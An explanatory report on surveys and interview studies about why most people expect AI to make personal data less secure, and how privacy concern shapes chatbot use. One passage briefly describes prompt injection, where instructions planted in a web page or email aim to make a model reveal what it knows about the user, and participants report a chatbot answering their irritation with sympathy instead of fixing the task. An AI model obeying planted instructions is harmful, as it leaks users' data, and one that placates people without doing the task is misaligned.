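# Why many people expect AI to make their personal information less secure, and how privacy concern affects their use of AI

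## The question and the terms needed to follow it

In a February 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, 71% of US adults predicted that the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) will make their personal information less secure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Personal information is data that identifies someone or that others can link to them, such as a name, a face, a medical detail or a history of conversations with a chatbot (a program like ChatGPT or Gemini that answers in conversation).

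That number raises two questions: why so many people expect AI to make their data less secure, and whether the worry changes what they do, for instance by keeping them away from chatbots or making them careful about what they type. Answering one does not settle the other, because people may have good reasons to expect less security and still use AI, or they may avoid it for reasons unrelated to their data.

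### Security and privacy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *information security* as the protection of information and systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. Data is secure when only permitted people can see it, nobody has improperly altered it, and those who need it can access it.

Privacy is the broader idea. It means control over, or appropriate limits on, who learns what about a person, even when the use is authorised and lawful. Good security helps to protect privacy, but NIST explains in *Relationship Between Cybersecurity and Privacy* that it is not enough, because ordinary data handling can create privacy risks without any security incident. Anderson, Gilbert and Grayson (2025), in *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1*, a draft guide for organisations, give the example of "smart" electricity meters. The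 meters worked as intended, but they recorded household power use in enough detail to give insight into how people behaved at home, which could make people feel watched.

The same distinction between security and privacy applies to chatbots. If a woman describes her depression to a chatbot, and a thief later breaks into the company's servers and copies the log, that is a security failure. If the company instead uses the log to train its next model, as the terms she accepted allow, security is intact because everyone who used the log was authorized to. She may still feel that the company has taken something she meant for a single conversation, which is a privacy matter.

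Pew's respondents could answer "less secure", "more secure", not much difference or not sure. "Less secure" was the closest answer for someone with the training case in mind, so the 71% who chose it probably include people with both kinds of complaint, though we can't tell from the results how many had each. Pew also asked about the increased use of AI in general, not the respondent's own use. A person who has never used a chatbot can reasonably expect trouble from the AI that criminals, employers or the police use.

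### A forecast, a worry, an opinion and an act

A security expectation is a prediction about whether AI will make a person's information more or less secure. Privacy concern is how much a person worries about the collection and use of their data. An attitude to AI is an overall judgement for or against it. Behaviour is what the person does, such as using a chatbot, avoiding it, leaving names out of prompts or changing a setting.

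Ruth, an imaginary bookkeeper, predicts that AI will make her personal information less secure because she has read that criminals use it. She hardly worries about this, since she assumes her details leaked years ago. She likes AI on the whole and thinks it will do medicine a lot of good, but she never uses chatbots because her employer blocks them at work and she has no use for one at home. A researcher who knew only that she makes this prediction and doesn't use chatbots would wrongly conclude that fear for her data stops her from using them.

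In the Pew survey, many adults who expected AI to make their personal information less secure still used chatbots or did not expect AI to be bad for them overall. 71% expected less security and 49% said they use chatbots. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least about 20% of adults must be in both groups. Gottfried and colleagues also asked what effect AI will have on respondents personally over the next 20 years, and 31% expected a negative one. So at least 40% of adults expect their data to be less secure without predicting that AI will be bad for them overall. The true overlaps could be much larger than these minimums.

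Questionnaires often blur these distinctions. In *Is it a concern or a preference?* (2022), Colnago, Cranor and colleagues asked US participants how far each of 69 statements described an attitude, a preference, a concern, an expectation, a decision or a behaviour. Thirty of the statements came from widely used privacy questionnaires, and the researchers wrote the other 39. No statement matched only one category. Participants read many statements meant to measure concern as describing something else, such as a preference. A high "concern" score may therefore partly reflect what people would like rather than how much they worry.

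"Expectation" also has more than one meaning. A customer who expects a bank to keep her records safe may be predicting that it will or insisting that it should. *Types of Privacy Expectations* (2020) argues that people hold distinct types of expectation about privacy, where earlier research had mostly assumed one. Pew asked people what they predict will happen.

People's behaviour can differ from their stated views in either direction. Researchers have long argued over a "privacy paradox", in which people claim to care about privacy but act as though they don't. Colnago, Cranor and Acquisti (2023), in *Is There a Reverse Privacy Paradox?*, looked for the opposite mismatch, in people who speak dismissively of privacy but still take steps to protect it. People can also expect harm and carry on without being inconsistent, if the benefit seems to outweigh the harm. This is the central idea of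 a theory called the privacy calculus.

### The path of one message

Suppose a bus driver tells a chatbot that his new blood-pressure tablets make him dizzy and asks whether he can still work his shift. The message contains a health detail and a hint about his employer, and his account links both to his identity.

His phone normally encrypts the message before sending it, which means scrambling it so that anyone who intercepts it can't read it. The weak point at this stage is the phone itself, where the message could be seen by malicious software, a browser add-on that reads the screen, or a colleague who knows the passcode. The company's servers then unscramble the message, because the model usually works on readable text. Encrypting the message on its way to the company therefore protects the driver from eavesdroppers, but the company can still read everything he sends.

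The model then produces a reply. If the chatbot can also search the web or open his email, it may send parts of the message to other firms and may bring back harmful material. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow them and reveal what it knows about the user.

The company then stores the exchange so that the driver can return to it, and its systems may also keep technical logs. The message is now in one place with many others, and a stolen password, a break-in, a programming error or an employee who looks without permission could expose it. Anderson and colleagues class unauthorized access by employees, like theft by outsiders, as both a security problem and a privacy problem.

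Staff or contractors may also read what the driver wrote, either because software flagged the conversation as a possible safety problem or because the company sampled it to check the quality of the answers. This raises only a question of privacy if the terms allow it, but it becomes a security failure too if a reviewer copies the text and passes it to a friend.

The company may then use the message for training, which adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in a very large body of text. The finished model can memorise some passages, which an attacker may try to extract, but it does not store conversations as a set of records. A subtler attack, called membership inference, tries only to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. A model can also guess things a person has not disclosed, such as their age or state of health,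 from the way they write.

Finally, the driver deletes the chat. It disappears from his screen at once, but backup copies may remain for some time, and a legal demand or safety rule may require the company to keep the original. Deleting the chat does not undo any training already done on it. As long as a copy survives, it can be stolen, exposed by mistake or read by someone who is curious. The company's practices and the user's settings determine how many of these steps a real message goes through.

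Respondents may have had more than chatbot messages in mind, and four broader concerns may help explain the 71%. AI companies collect vast amounts of data from the internet and from people who confide in their products. Data breaches, in which personal information reaches people who have no right to it, may grow worse as companies store more data and attackers use AI to find ways in. Deepfakes, which are AI-made images, videos or voice recordings that imitate real people, can help a fraudster persuade a relative or a bank to hand over money or data. AI also makes surveillance easier, because software can search footage and records for one person far faster than people can. Of the four, only breaches are always a failure of security in NIST's sense. Much collection and surveillance is lawful, and a deepfake may need only a voice recording that its owner posted publicly.

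### Panels, margins of error and experiments

Pew's figure comes from a probability panel, a standing group of survey-takers that Pew recruits by random sampling. *Methodology* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Pew mails letters to a random sample of home addresses from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and invites the adult in each household who has the next birthday. For the February survey, it sampled 5,854 panel members, and 5,119 responded, 189 of them by telephone.

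The response rate was 87%, but it falls to 3% after counting the people Pew originally approached who never joined the panel or have since dropped out. Pew compensates by weighting, which means counting some respondents more and others less until the sample matches known features of the population. Weighting cannot fully correct for differences that nobody has measured. For example, people who guard their data closely may also be more likely to throw away letters from pollsters, in which case even a careful panel would undercount them.

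The margin of error is how far a result is likely to be from the truth because the pollster interviewed a sample rather than everyone. Pollsters usually set it at 95% confidence, which means that if they ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results should fall within the margin of the true share. For a simple random sample, the formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. With 5,119 respondents and a share of one half, which gives the widest margin, the result is 1.4 percentage points. Pew's published margin is slightly wider, at 1.6 points, because it accounts for weighting. The true share behind the 71% should lie between about 69% and 73%.

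Survey results for small groups have wide margins of error. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' professional association, gives a margin of 6.9 points for a subgroup of 200. The margin on a change between two surveys is also wider than the margin on either survey. If each has a margin of 1.6 points, a shift of less than about 2.3 points could easily be chance. These margins cover only sampling error. A badly worded question can also distort the result, and AAPOR stresses that nobody can measure by how much.

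An opt-in panel is made up of volunteers whom a company recruits through advertisements, reward websites or self-enrolment. Nobody knows how likely any given person was to join, so the margin of error does not apply, and applying the results to a whole country requires stronger assumptions. OPRE (2024), a research office in the US health department, notes that people without internet access have no chance of being included. This is a problem for research on chatbots because the panel leaves out a group that can contain hardly any users.

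In 2021 Pew tested three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels, with almost 30,000 interviews in total, against 28 benchmarks drawn mostly from high-quality government data. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average and the probability-based panels by 2.6, according to Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. The gap was wider among adults under 30, with average errors of 11.2 and 3.6 points. Pew had an interest in the result because one of the probability-based panels was its own, but the other two performed about as well.

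Much of the trouble with online opt-in polls comes from people who click through them for the reward. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) analysed an opt-in survey of 11,114 adults from November 2024, in which 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station and 18% fell for at least one of four such trap questions. Removing those respondents improved the data somewhat. Another filter, which kept only respondents whose names and addresses matched a register of voters, backfired. About half of the sample had declined to give those details, and by one test they were the more honest half: 3% of them said "yes" to ten or more of 15 yes/no questions, a sign of careless or false answering, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Using this filter on a privacy survey would therefore remove many of the people who are careful with their data.

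Even a survey with a perfect sample cannot show that worry keeps people off AI, because other factors, such as age, may affect both worry and use. Pew found that adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT. A randomised experiment avoids this problem. A researcher might offer a chatbot to 1,000 people and tell about half of them, chosen at random, that the company will train on their conversations. Apart from chance differences, the two groups will be alike in age, temperament and everything else, so if clearly fewer people in the warned group accept the offer, the warning is the reason. However, many such experiments use volunteers from opt-in panels. Their results can establish that a warning puts some people off, but the share put off may be different in the country as a whole.

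## Opinion surveys on whether AI will make personal data less secure

Between 17 and 23 February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 US adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) will make your personal information" more secure or less secure. Of those surveyed, 71% said less secure and 3% said more secure. Another 10% thought it would not make much difference, 16% were not sure, and fewer than 0.5% skipped the question. A chart on Pew's website mislabels the 3% as "most secure", but Gottfried and colleagues give "more secure" in the full list of questions and answers.

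Some people tend to pick the first answer they see, so Pew varied whether "more secure" or "less secure" came first. The other two answers always came last. The order therefore can't explain the 68-point gap.

The same respondents were much more divided about AI in general. Over the next 20 years, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one, while 31% expected a negative effect on themselves and 23% a positive one. Part of the contrast comes from the answer options. Those two questions let people say that AI would be equally positive and negative, and more than a quarter did so each time, but the question about personal data had no such option. Someone who thinks AI will help both thieves and the banks trying to catch them had to choose "not much difference" or pick a side. Even so, only one other question about AI's course produced comparable agreement, with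 63% saying AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

In Pew's published list, that question about speed comes immediately before the one about personal information. People who have just said that AI is moving too fast may be more likely to predict harm from it. Pew did not test a different order, so nobody knows whether this one added a point or two to the 71%.

The survey's cumulative response rate was only 3% because Pew lost people at every stage. About 12% of the people it approached answered a recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited agreed to join the panel, 40% of those who joined were still active by February, and 87% of the members it sampled took part. Pew's weighting accounts for how often people use the internet, which matters for a survey about AI. But the weighting cannot correct for a shortage of people who guard their data closely, so 71% may be slightly too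 low.

### What "less secure" leaves open

Pew did not define AI in the question, and respondents had different things in mind. Earlier in the survey, Gottfried and colleagues asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%) and generative AI or language models (6%). Only 1% named scams, fraud or impersonation. More people may have thought of fraud when they reached the data question, since the word "secure" could have prompted it. Still, the answers suggest that many people were thinking mainly of chatbots, and that some had only a vague idea of AI from films.

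The question also did not specify who would be responsible or include a scale of severity, so "less secure" covers both people who expect a few more spam calls and people who expect to lose their savings. It gave no timeframe, although the questions about AI's overall impact specified 20 years.

The answers also don't show how secure people think their data is now. People who believe criminals already have their details might reasonably answer that AI "will not make much difference", because they have little left to lose. Some of the 10% who chose that answer could therefore be more pessimistic about their data than some of the 71%. Pew did not ask how much any of this worries people.

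A breakdown by group would help with some of these puzzles, but Pew has not published one for this question by age, sex, race, party or chatbot use. The sample could support a comparison by chatbot use, since it contains 2,605 users and 2,502 non-users, each with a margin of error of 2.2 points, which is enough to detect a difference of a little over three points. Without that breakdown, it is certain only that at least 41% of chatbot users (20% of all adults) and at least 43% of non-users expect less security.

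Answers to related questions differ between groups, but they do not show which groups expect AI to make personal data less secure. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) found that women are more likely than men to be negative about AI's effect on them personally (33% to 27%) and to think AI is advancing too quickly (68% to 58%). Adults under 30 are more likely than those over 50 to expect a negative effect on themselves (37% to 28%). Democrats are more likely than Republicans to lack confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (65% to 53%).

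But these gaps may not carry over to the question about personal data. Opinion on the speed of AI was almost as one-sided, and the share saying "too quickly" ranged only from 61% to 65% across age groups, even though the same groups differed clearly about AI's impact. When most people in a country agree, there is less room for groups to differ. The best guess is that majorities of both sexes and parties expect AI to make personal data less secure, and that the share is somewhat higher among women than men.

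### Why Pew's earlier questions do not make a trend

In *How Americans View Data Privacy*, published in October 2023, Pew reported that 81% of people who had heard of AI said companies' use of it would lead to people's information being used in ways they would not be comfortable with, and 80% said it would lead to uses that nobody originally intended. In a separate Pew survey in summer 2023, 53% said AI does more to hurt than to help people's ability to keep their personal information private, while 10% said it does more to help.

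Neither the 18-point rise from 53% to 71% in under three years nor the 10-point fall from 81% to 71% shows a change in opinion, because the questions differ in almost every respect that matters. The 81% is about companies and concerns uses that may be lawful, so it measures views on privacy. The 53% is about how AI was already affecting people in general in 2023. The 71%, from 2026, is a forecast about the security of respondents' own data.

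The group of people answering also changed, as the share of US adults who had heard at least a little about AI rose from 89% in the summer of 2023 to 96% by February 2026. A question asked only of people who have heard of AI therefore reaches more of the public over time, including people who paid no attention to the subject before.

Pew asked two related questions with identical wording in August 2024 and February 2026. The share of adults with little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59% both times, while the share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62% to 67%. These results are the best evidence of change over those 18 months, but Pew would need to repeat its February 2026 question about personal data to show whether expectations about data security have changed.

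### Companies and governments in other countries

No international survey has asked Pew's question, but several have asked whether people trust those who hold their data. The broadest is the AI Monitor, an annual survey by the polling company Ipsos. In March and April 2026, Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries, and on average 47% agreed with the statement "I trust that companies that use artificial intelligence will protect my personal data". Agreement ranged from 74% in India to 34% in the United States and 26% in France.

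The average has barely moved. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter in the Stanford institute's annual report on AI, gives the earlier results as 50% in 2023, 47% in 2024 and 48% in 2025. Ipsos changes its list of countries from year to year, and adding a few trusting or distrustful ones could shift the average by a point or two, so the small fall since 2023 may not be real. During the same period, chatbots became an everyday product for hundreds of millions of people without making the public, on average, much more or less trusting of how companies handle data.

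Ipsos's wording calls for some caution because some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them. This habit is more common in some countries than in others, so it may account for part of the gap between India and France. People may also disagree with the statement without expecting AI to make their data less secure. A Frenchwoman who does not trust companies to protect her data may think that they never did, and that AI changes nothing.

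Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that in 2025, 54% of people across 30 countries trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while 48% trusted companies to keep their data safe. In the United States, only 31% trusted the government to regulate AI, the lowest share of any country in the survey.

People are less confident when the government itself uses AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed people in 2025 and published the results in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026). The survey asked how confident people were, from 0 to 10, that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes, and counted answers of 6 or more as confident. On average, 43% were confident of services better suited to individual needs and 42% of lower costs. The lowest figure of the six was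 the 32% who were confident that agencies would protect personal information "from unauthorised access or misuse".

That phrase is closer to the technical meaning of security than anything in Pew's or Ipsos's questions. Somewhat more than four in ten of all respondents were not confident, and about a quarter typically gave the neutral answer or said they did not know, so the other 68% do not necessarily expect a breach.

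The OECD also asked, without mentioning AI, whether a public agency would use personal data only for legitimate purposes, and 52% thought this likely. It notes that this is 20 points higher than the share who trust agencies to protect data when using AI. AI may explain some of that gap, but the first question is about misuse by the agency and the second is about unauthorised access, and someone can trust an agency's intentions but doubt its security. To isolate the effect of AI, the OECD would have to ask half its respondents whether agencies would protect data from unauthorised access when using AI, and ask the other half the same question without mentioning AI.

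The largest of these studies, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, University of Melbourne, 2025), surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 85% were concerned about cybersecurity risks such as hacking and malware, more than about any other risk listed, and 82% were concerned about loss of privacy or intellectual property. Fewer people said they had experienced or observed these harms from AI, at 44% for cybersecurity and 41% for privacy or intellectual property.

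These figures are high partly because of how the researchers counted. "Concerned" covers everyone who said they were concerned to a moderate extent or more, so the 85% includes people who were only moderately worried. The privacy item also covers copyright, so a novelist worried only about her copyright is counted along with patients worried about their medical records. The 44% is an unreliable measure of how many people were victims, because "observed" could include something that happened to a colleague, and people who are hacked can rarely tell whether the attacker used AI.

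Official surveys in Europe also find concern about privacy, with the same problems of wording. In a Eurobarometer survey that the European Commission published in February 2025, 84% of EU residents agreed that AI and robots at work need careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. Few people would favour careless management, so the figure shows that Europeans take privacy seriously but gives little indication of what they think will happen to it.

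### Trust, knowledge, age and sex

Concern about AI's risks hardly varies between rich and poor countries, so it does little to explain why some trust AI more than others. Gillespie and colleagues found that 79% of people in advanced economies and 78% in emerging ones were concerned about these risks, yet only 39% in advanced economies trusted AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging ones. Indians and Americans, for example, seem to see similar dangers but disagree about whether anyone has them under control.

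People who think AI is adequately regulated also tend to trust it. In India, 73% of respondents thought current safeguards were adequate to make AI safe, compared with 32% in France and 29% in the United States. In the Ipsos survey, the shares who trust companies with their data were similar, at 74%, 26% and 34% respectively. Three countries are too few to prove much, but belief in adequate regulation and trust in AI were also closely related across individuals. The correlation was 0.67, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

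However, Gillespie and colleagues found that 83% of people were unaware of any law, regulation or policy in their country that applies to AI. When such people call the rules adequate, they are probably expressing general confidence in the authorities. If so, the correlation shows that people who trust the authorities also trust AI, but it is not evidence that better laws would reassure anyone.

The samples also complicate comparisons with poorer countries. Stanford HAI notes that online surveys in emerging economies can over-represent younger, urban and educated people, who tend to be more positive about AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between rich and poor countries remained after they adjusted for age and education, but they could not adjust for every difference between, for example, Nigerians with a good internet connection and those without.

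The OECD's analysts tested the explanations more closely by comparing several at once. They used regression, which estimates how much one characteristic matters among people who are alike in the others. They counted how many of the six outcomes each person was confident about, then looked at which characteristics went with a higher count.

| Comparison between otherwise similar people | Extra outcomes they were confident about, out of six |
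| --- | --- |
| Those who expect the government to regulate new technology appropriately, against those who do not | 0.75 |
| Those who could explain AI to others, against those who do not know what it is | 0.74 |
| Ages 18–29, against 50 and over | 0.35 |
| Those who think agencies use personal data only for legitimate purposes, against those who think this unlikely | 0.25 |
| Men, against women | 0.21 |
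| People with a post-secondary degree, against those who did not finish upper secondary school | 0.12 |

Trust and knowledge were linked to much larger differences in confidence than age and sex were. But the analysis measured confidence in government AI as a whole, and data protection was only one of the six outcomes it covered, so the results apply to expectations about personal data only by extension. People who expect their country to reduce its greenhouse gas emissions were confident about 0.39 more outcomes, a bigger difference than the one for trusting agencies with data, even though emissions have no obvious connection with AI. The OECD suggests that expectations about emissions and AI both reflect a general judgement about whether the government can manage hard problems. If that is right, much of the apparent opinion about AI and data is actually opinion about the state.

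The OECD found that people who trust their government are more hopeful about its use of AI, but that high-trust countries are not reliably more hopeful than low-trust ones. In countries including Norway, Iceland and the United Kingdom, more than 40% of people were not confident about any of the six outcomes. In the Melbourne data, however, Gillespie and colleagues list Norway among the advanced economies with comparatively high trust in AI. The OECD survey asked about government agencies and the Melbourne survey asked about AI more broadly, so it may not be possible to label a country as simply "trusting" or "sceptical".

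Knowledge has a more limited effect than the table suggests. In the OECD survey, even people who said they could explain AI were less likely to expect it to protect personal information than to expect better services. Respondents also rated their own knowledge, and enthusiasts may have overrated theirs. Pew found that 29% of Americans who had heard a lot about AI expected it to affect them positively, compared with 17% of those who had heard a little. The share expecting a negative effect was 31% in both groups, but only 12% of those who had heard a lot were not sure, compared with 24% of those who had heard a little.

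Survey findings on age appear to conflict. Across the OECD, 41% of people aged 50 and over were confident about none of the six outcomes, compared with 24% of those under 30. In the United States, however, the youngest adults are the most negative about AI's impact. Differences in countries and questions could explain this, but so could the way the OECD counts "don't know" answers. It classes anyone who is confident about none of the six outcomes as very sceptical, including people who answer "don't know" to all six. Older people are more often unsure about AI, so some of the older people in its very sceptical group are probably undecided. In Pew's survey, 29% of those over 65 could not say how AI would affect them, compared with 12% of those under 30.

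Women were somewhat more sceptical than men in both surveys. In the OECD's data, 38% of women and 31% of men were confident about none of the outcomes. The gap is not due to women avoiding the technology, since American men and women are now about equally likely to use chatbots.

### South Korea

Enthusiasm for AI does not always come with trust in those who run it. In Ipsos's surveys, South Koreans are excited about AI products but show little trust in companies to protect their data.

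The Melbourne data separate the two judgements. In South Korea, 49% of respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, the highest share in any advanced economy in the study, compared with 35% in the United States. Yet only 37% of Koreans considered laws and safeguards adequate, below the global average of 43%. Excitement about AI seems to rise with belief in its benefits, and trust in companies with belief in the safeguards. These two beliefs are harder to tell apart in India and the United States, where they happen to align.

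Koreans were among the most positive respondents in the OECD survey about government use of AI, and 54% expected their government to regulate new technologies appropriately, up 12 points since 2023, the largest increase in any country. A smaller share, 37%, find existing safeguards adequate, but that question was about rules already in force rather than what the government would do about new technologies, and the surveys were months apart. Koreans may reasonably think that the rules are still too weak but that the government is likely to improve them. If so, their low trust in companies would be a judgement about companies rather than about AI, though Koreans were not asked for their reasons in any of these surveys.

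### Evidence of rising trust

Some surveys show the public becoming more favorable toward AI. The Advertising Research Foundation, an industry research body, reported that Americans' trust in AI rose by 16 points in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that in Ipsos's worldwide surveys, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. If trust is growing that fast, the 71% figure might reflect an earlier period when people were more worried.

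Other data on American opinion contradict the rise. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) finds that Americans are "souring on AI" even as they find more uses for it, and that the AI industry is now among the least trusted that the polling company tracks. The report describes distrust as almost entirely limited to rich English-speaking countries. That claim is too simple, at least for personal data, since the French trust companies with their data even less than Americans do.

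People could come to trust AI more in general without trusting it more with their data. Gillespie and colleagues found that people trust AI's technical ability more than its safety and security. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year may well come to trust its answers, and tell a pollster that she trusts AI more, without changing her mind about what the company does with her messages.

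In Germany, the share of people in Ipsos's surveys who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose by 12 points between 2022 and 2025, while the share in the Melbourne surveys who were concerned about AI's risks rose from 65% to 79% between 2022 and 2024. The same person could easily hold both views. But across the 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed in both years, the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 50% to 41%, which is hard to reconcile with the rising optimism in Ipsos's surveys. The periods overlap only partly, and Ipsos asks people whether they agree with a statement about products and services, while the Melbourne team asked them to compare benefits and risks. Until someone asks the same people both questions, the safest reading is that general attitudes to AI are unsettled, whereas trust in companies with personal data has been flat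 and fairly low for as long as Ipsos and Pew have measured it.

### Polls by companies that sell protection

Firms that sell identity protection and security software also publish surveys about AI and personal data, and some of these report concern near 90%. These firms gain customers when people are afraid, and they decide which questions to ask and which results to release. If a firm asks ten questions and publicises only the most alarming result, its press release can be misleading even if every number in it is accurate.

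A question's wording can increase the level of concern that a survey reports. For example, a firm might ask, "How concerned are you that criminals will use AI to steal your identity?" and offer four answers: very, somewhat, slightly and not at all. This wording implies that criminals will do so. If the firm then adds up the first three answers, it will get close to 90% in almost any country, because the total leaves out only people who are not at all concerned. Even with a stricter cut-off and no product to sell, the Melbourne team got a figure of 85%.

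Sampling is another weakness. A security company that surveys its own customers or newsletter readers is asking people who have already shown that they worry about security. An opt-in panel is better, even though some of its respondents are careless or dishonest.

A poll can be accurate even if its sponsor has a commercial interest in the result, and security firms are not the only sponsors with one. KPMG, which helped to pay for the Melbourne study, sells advice on managing AI, and the study recommends that organisations invest in managing it better. But the university researchers designed and ran the survey independently, and they published their methods, question wording and results for each country, so readers can see how they arrived at the 85%. A vendor's poll that publishes the same information is worth considering. One that gives only a percentage and a sample size should count for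 very little compared with Pew's survey, which let people say that AI would make no difference to their data or that they didn't know, as 26% did.

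## Interviews on why people worry

People who tell a pollster that AI will make their data "less secure" have no chance to say who they think will misuse it, or how. Interviewers reach far fewer people than surveys do, but they can ask about this and learn the reasons behind an answer. They sometimes find that a reason is based on a mistake.

*Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, Duke University, April 2026) is based on interviews with 21 American users of generative AI. The researchers recruited them between August and October 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The advertisement did not mention privacy or security, so that participants would be less likely to give answers that looked good or that they thought the researchers wanted. Eighteen participants used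 their favourite tool at least once a day.

The interviewer first asked which tools people used, which they had given up, what they had considered when choosing, and how beneficial and harmful they thought the tools were, then asked about privacy. Twenty participants then sketched screens that a company could use to explain what it does with data. One author works at Google, and a Google gift partly funded the research, which is relevant because five participants mostly used Google's Gemini.

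Privacy rarely decided which AI tool people chose. Fourteen interviewees mentioned popularity, 12 usefulness and seven price. Seven brought up privacy or security without being asked, but ten said companies gave them too little usable information about these when they were choosing. Privacy concerns had more effect once people were using the tools. Ten felt anxious about using AI for riskier purposes such as legal or confidential work, and three had used a tool less or stopped using it. Privacy settings did not reassure everyone, and one man said, "I don't have a lot of faith in those toggle switches."

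In October, the same group published *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who confide in chatbots. They interviewed 21 Americans who had at some point found a chatbot empathetic, all of whom had used one for therapy or companionship. In the summer of 2025, they again recruited participants through Prolific, without mentioning privacy. The interviewer asked participants to define empathy, compare a chatbot's empathy with a person's, and describe the benefits and concerns before asking about privacy directly.

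Between six and nine participants (25% to 44%, which the researchers call "some") raised privacy at the stage of general concerns. One of them said of chatbots, "You don't really know who's behind it," and pointed out that the law requires healthcare professionals to keep his information safe. Almost all the participants regarded a chatbot's empathy as simulated, but almost all also said they told it more when it seemed empathetic. Most did nothing to protect their privacy. One woman had talked to a chatbot at length about her grief for her father.

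### How far 21 interviews can go

Seven of the 21 participants thought about privacy when they chose a chatbot, but this doesn't show that a third of American users do. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, and these were volunteers from a paid research site. Interviews are better for finding the range of reasons people have than for measuring how common each reason is. In both Duke studies, the researchers heard nothing new after the 17th interview and did four more to check, which suggests that they had found most of the reasons that people like their participants would give.

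The interviewer can also create some of the worry. The April script includes the question "What are your security and privacy concerns?", which can prompt people to think of some. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), participants used a chatbot with an added privacy panel, and seven said that the study had made them think more about privacy. One said it had "opened my eyes to how much data I was feeding the chatbots". The panel probably alarmed this participant more than the questions did, but concerns that people raise before anyone mentions privacy are still better evidence.

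### Whom people fear

Two earlier interview studies help show which fears recur. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. The study is by the same Duke group, so its agreement with the other two studies is weaker evidence than it looks. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is by a separate team, based mainly at Virginia Tech, which recruited its 21 American participants partly through libraries, mailing lists and local advertisements.

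Participants in all four studies worried about the company that runs the chatbot. They expected it to keep what they typed, train models on it or sell it. Four of Wang's participants suspected that chatbots and their parent companies would sell their information to marketers. In the April study, three people who create content or use AI for creative work worried about what would happen to their ideas. One of them did not trust AI companies to keep an unproduced film script out of their models.

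Interviewees mention hackers less often than unwanted sharing of their data. In the mental health study, Kwesi and colleagues found that 13 of the 21 participants named the sharing of their chats with employers, insurers or other third parties as a main concern, while five focused on hacking or data breaches. One woman worried that her problems might count against her in job applications, and another that a lender might refuse her a loan. Much of what these people fear could happen without a break-in, so it is more a matter of privacy than of security.

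People often fear both a company that passes on data and another person who uses it. In the April interviews, one participant imagined the other side in a lawsuit obtaining a law firm's strategy. Three others were unsure whether their employers monitored what they typed into AI tools at work.

Participants rarely described the state as a threat. None of the main themes in the four studies concerns police or government agencies reading people's chats. Wang's team reports that six participants feared surveillance, but its example is of commercial tracking, from a woman who thought a chatbot would collect the websites she visited and what she watched on television. Participants who mentioned government tended to see it as a protector, though sometimes an ineffective one. The choice of topics may partly explain this, since booking a hotel is unlikely to make anyone think of the police. Undocumented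 immigrants might also have given different answers.

A few people worry about the AI itself. The man who did not know who was behind his chatbot also wondered what else a powerful AI could learn from his words. Another participant in the empathy study said that a friendly chatbot makes people lower their guard and reveal identifying details "without even knowing it". Two participants felt manipulated when a chatbot that had failed at a task responded to their irritation with sympathy instead of fixing the problem.

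Of the four broader concerns that might explain Pew's 71%, data collection is the one that interviewees most clearly raised unprompted. They also mentioned breaches and surveillance, but it is often unclear whether they did so before or after the interviewer brought up privacy. Deepfakes are not among the main themes, and the closest concern is one woman's fear of identity theft. Deepfakes may still play a part in the 71%, because these interviewers asked people about the AI they use themselves, not the AI that criminals use.

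### What people think happens to a conversation

Kwesi and colleagues found that 17 of the 21 users they interviewed had only a vague idea of how companies store or use their data. Seven also believed that health privacy rules such as the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protected what they told a chatbot. HIPAA applies to particular healthcare providers and firms that work with them, and most chatbot companies are neither. People who make this mistake worry less than they would if they knew the law.

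A chatbot's manner can have the same effect. A few participants in the October study assumed that the makers of an empathetic chatbot would take better care of their information. In the April study, ten people treated a tool's popularity as a sign that it was safer. One man reasoned that if he had a problem with something as big as ChatGPT, "everybody else will have a problem, too". That is somewhat reassuring if he expects a large company to have more to lose from a scandal, but popularity doesn't prevent a breach, and a company that holds millions of people's conversations is an attractive target.

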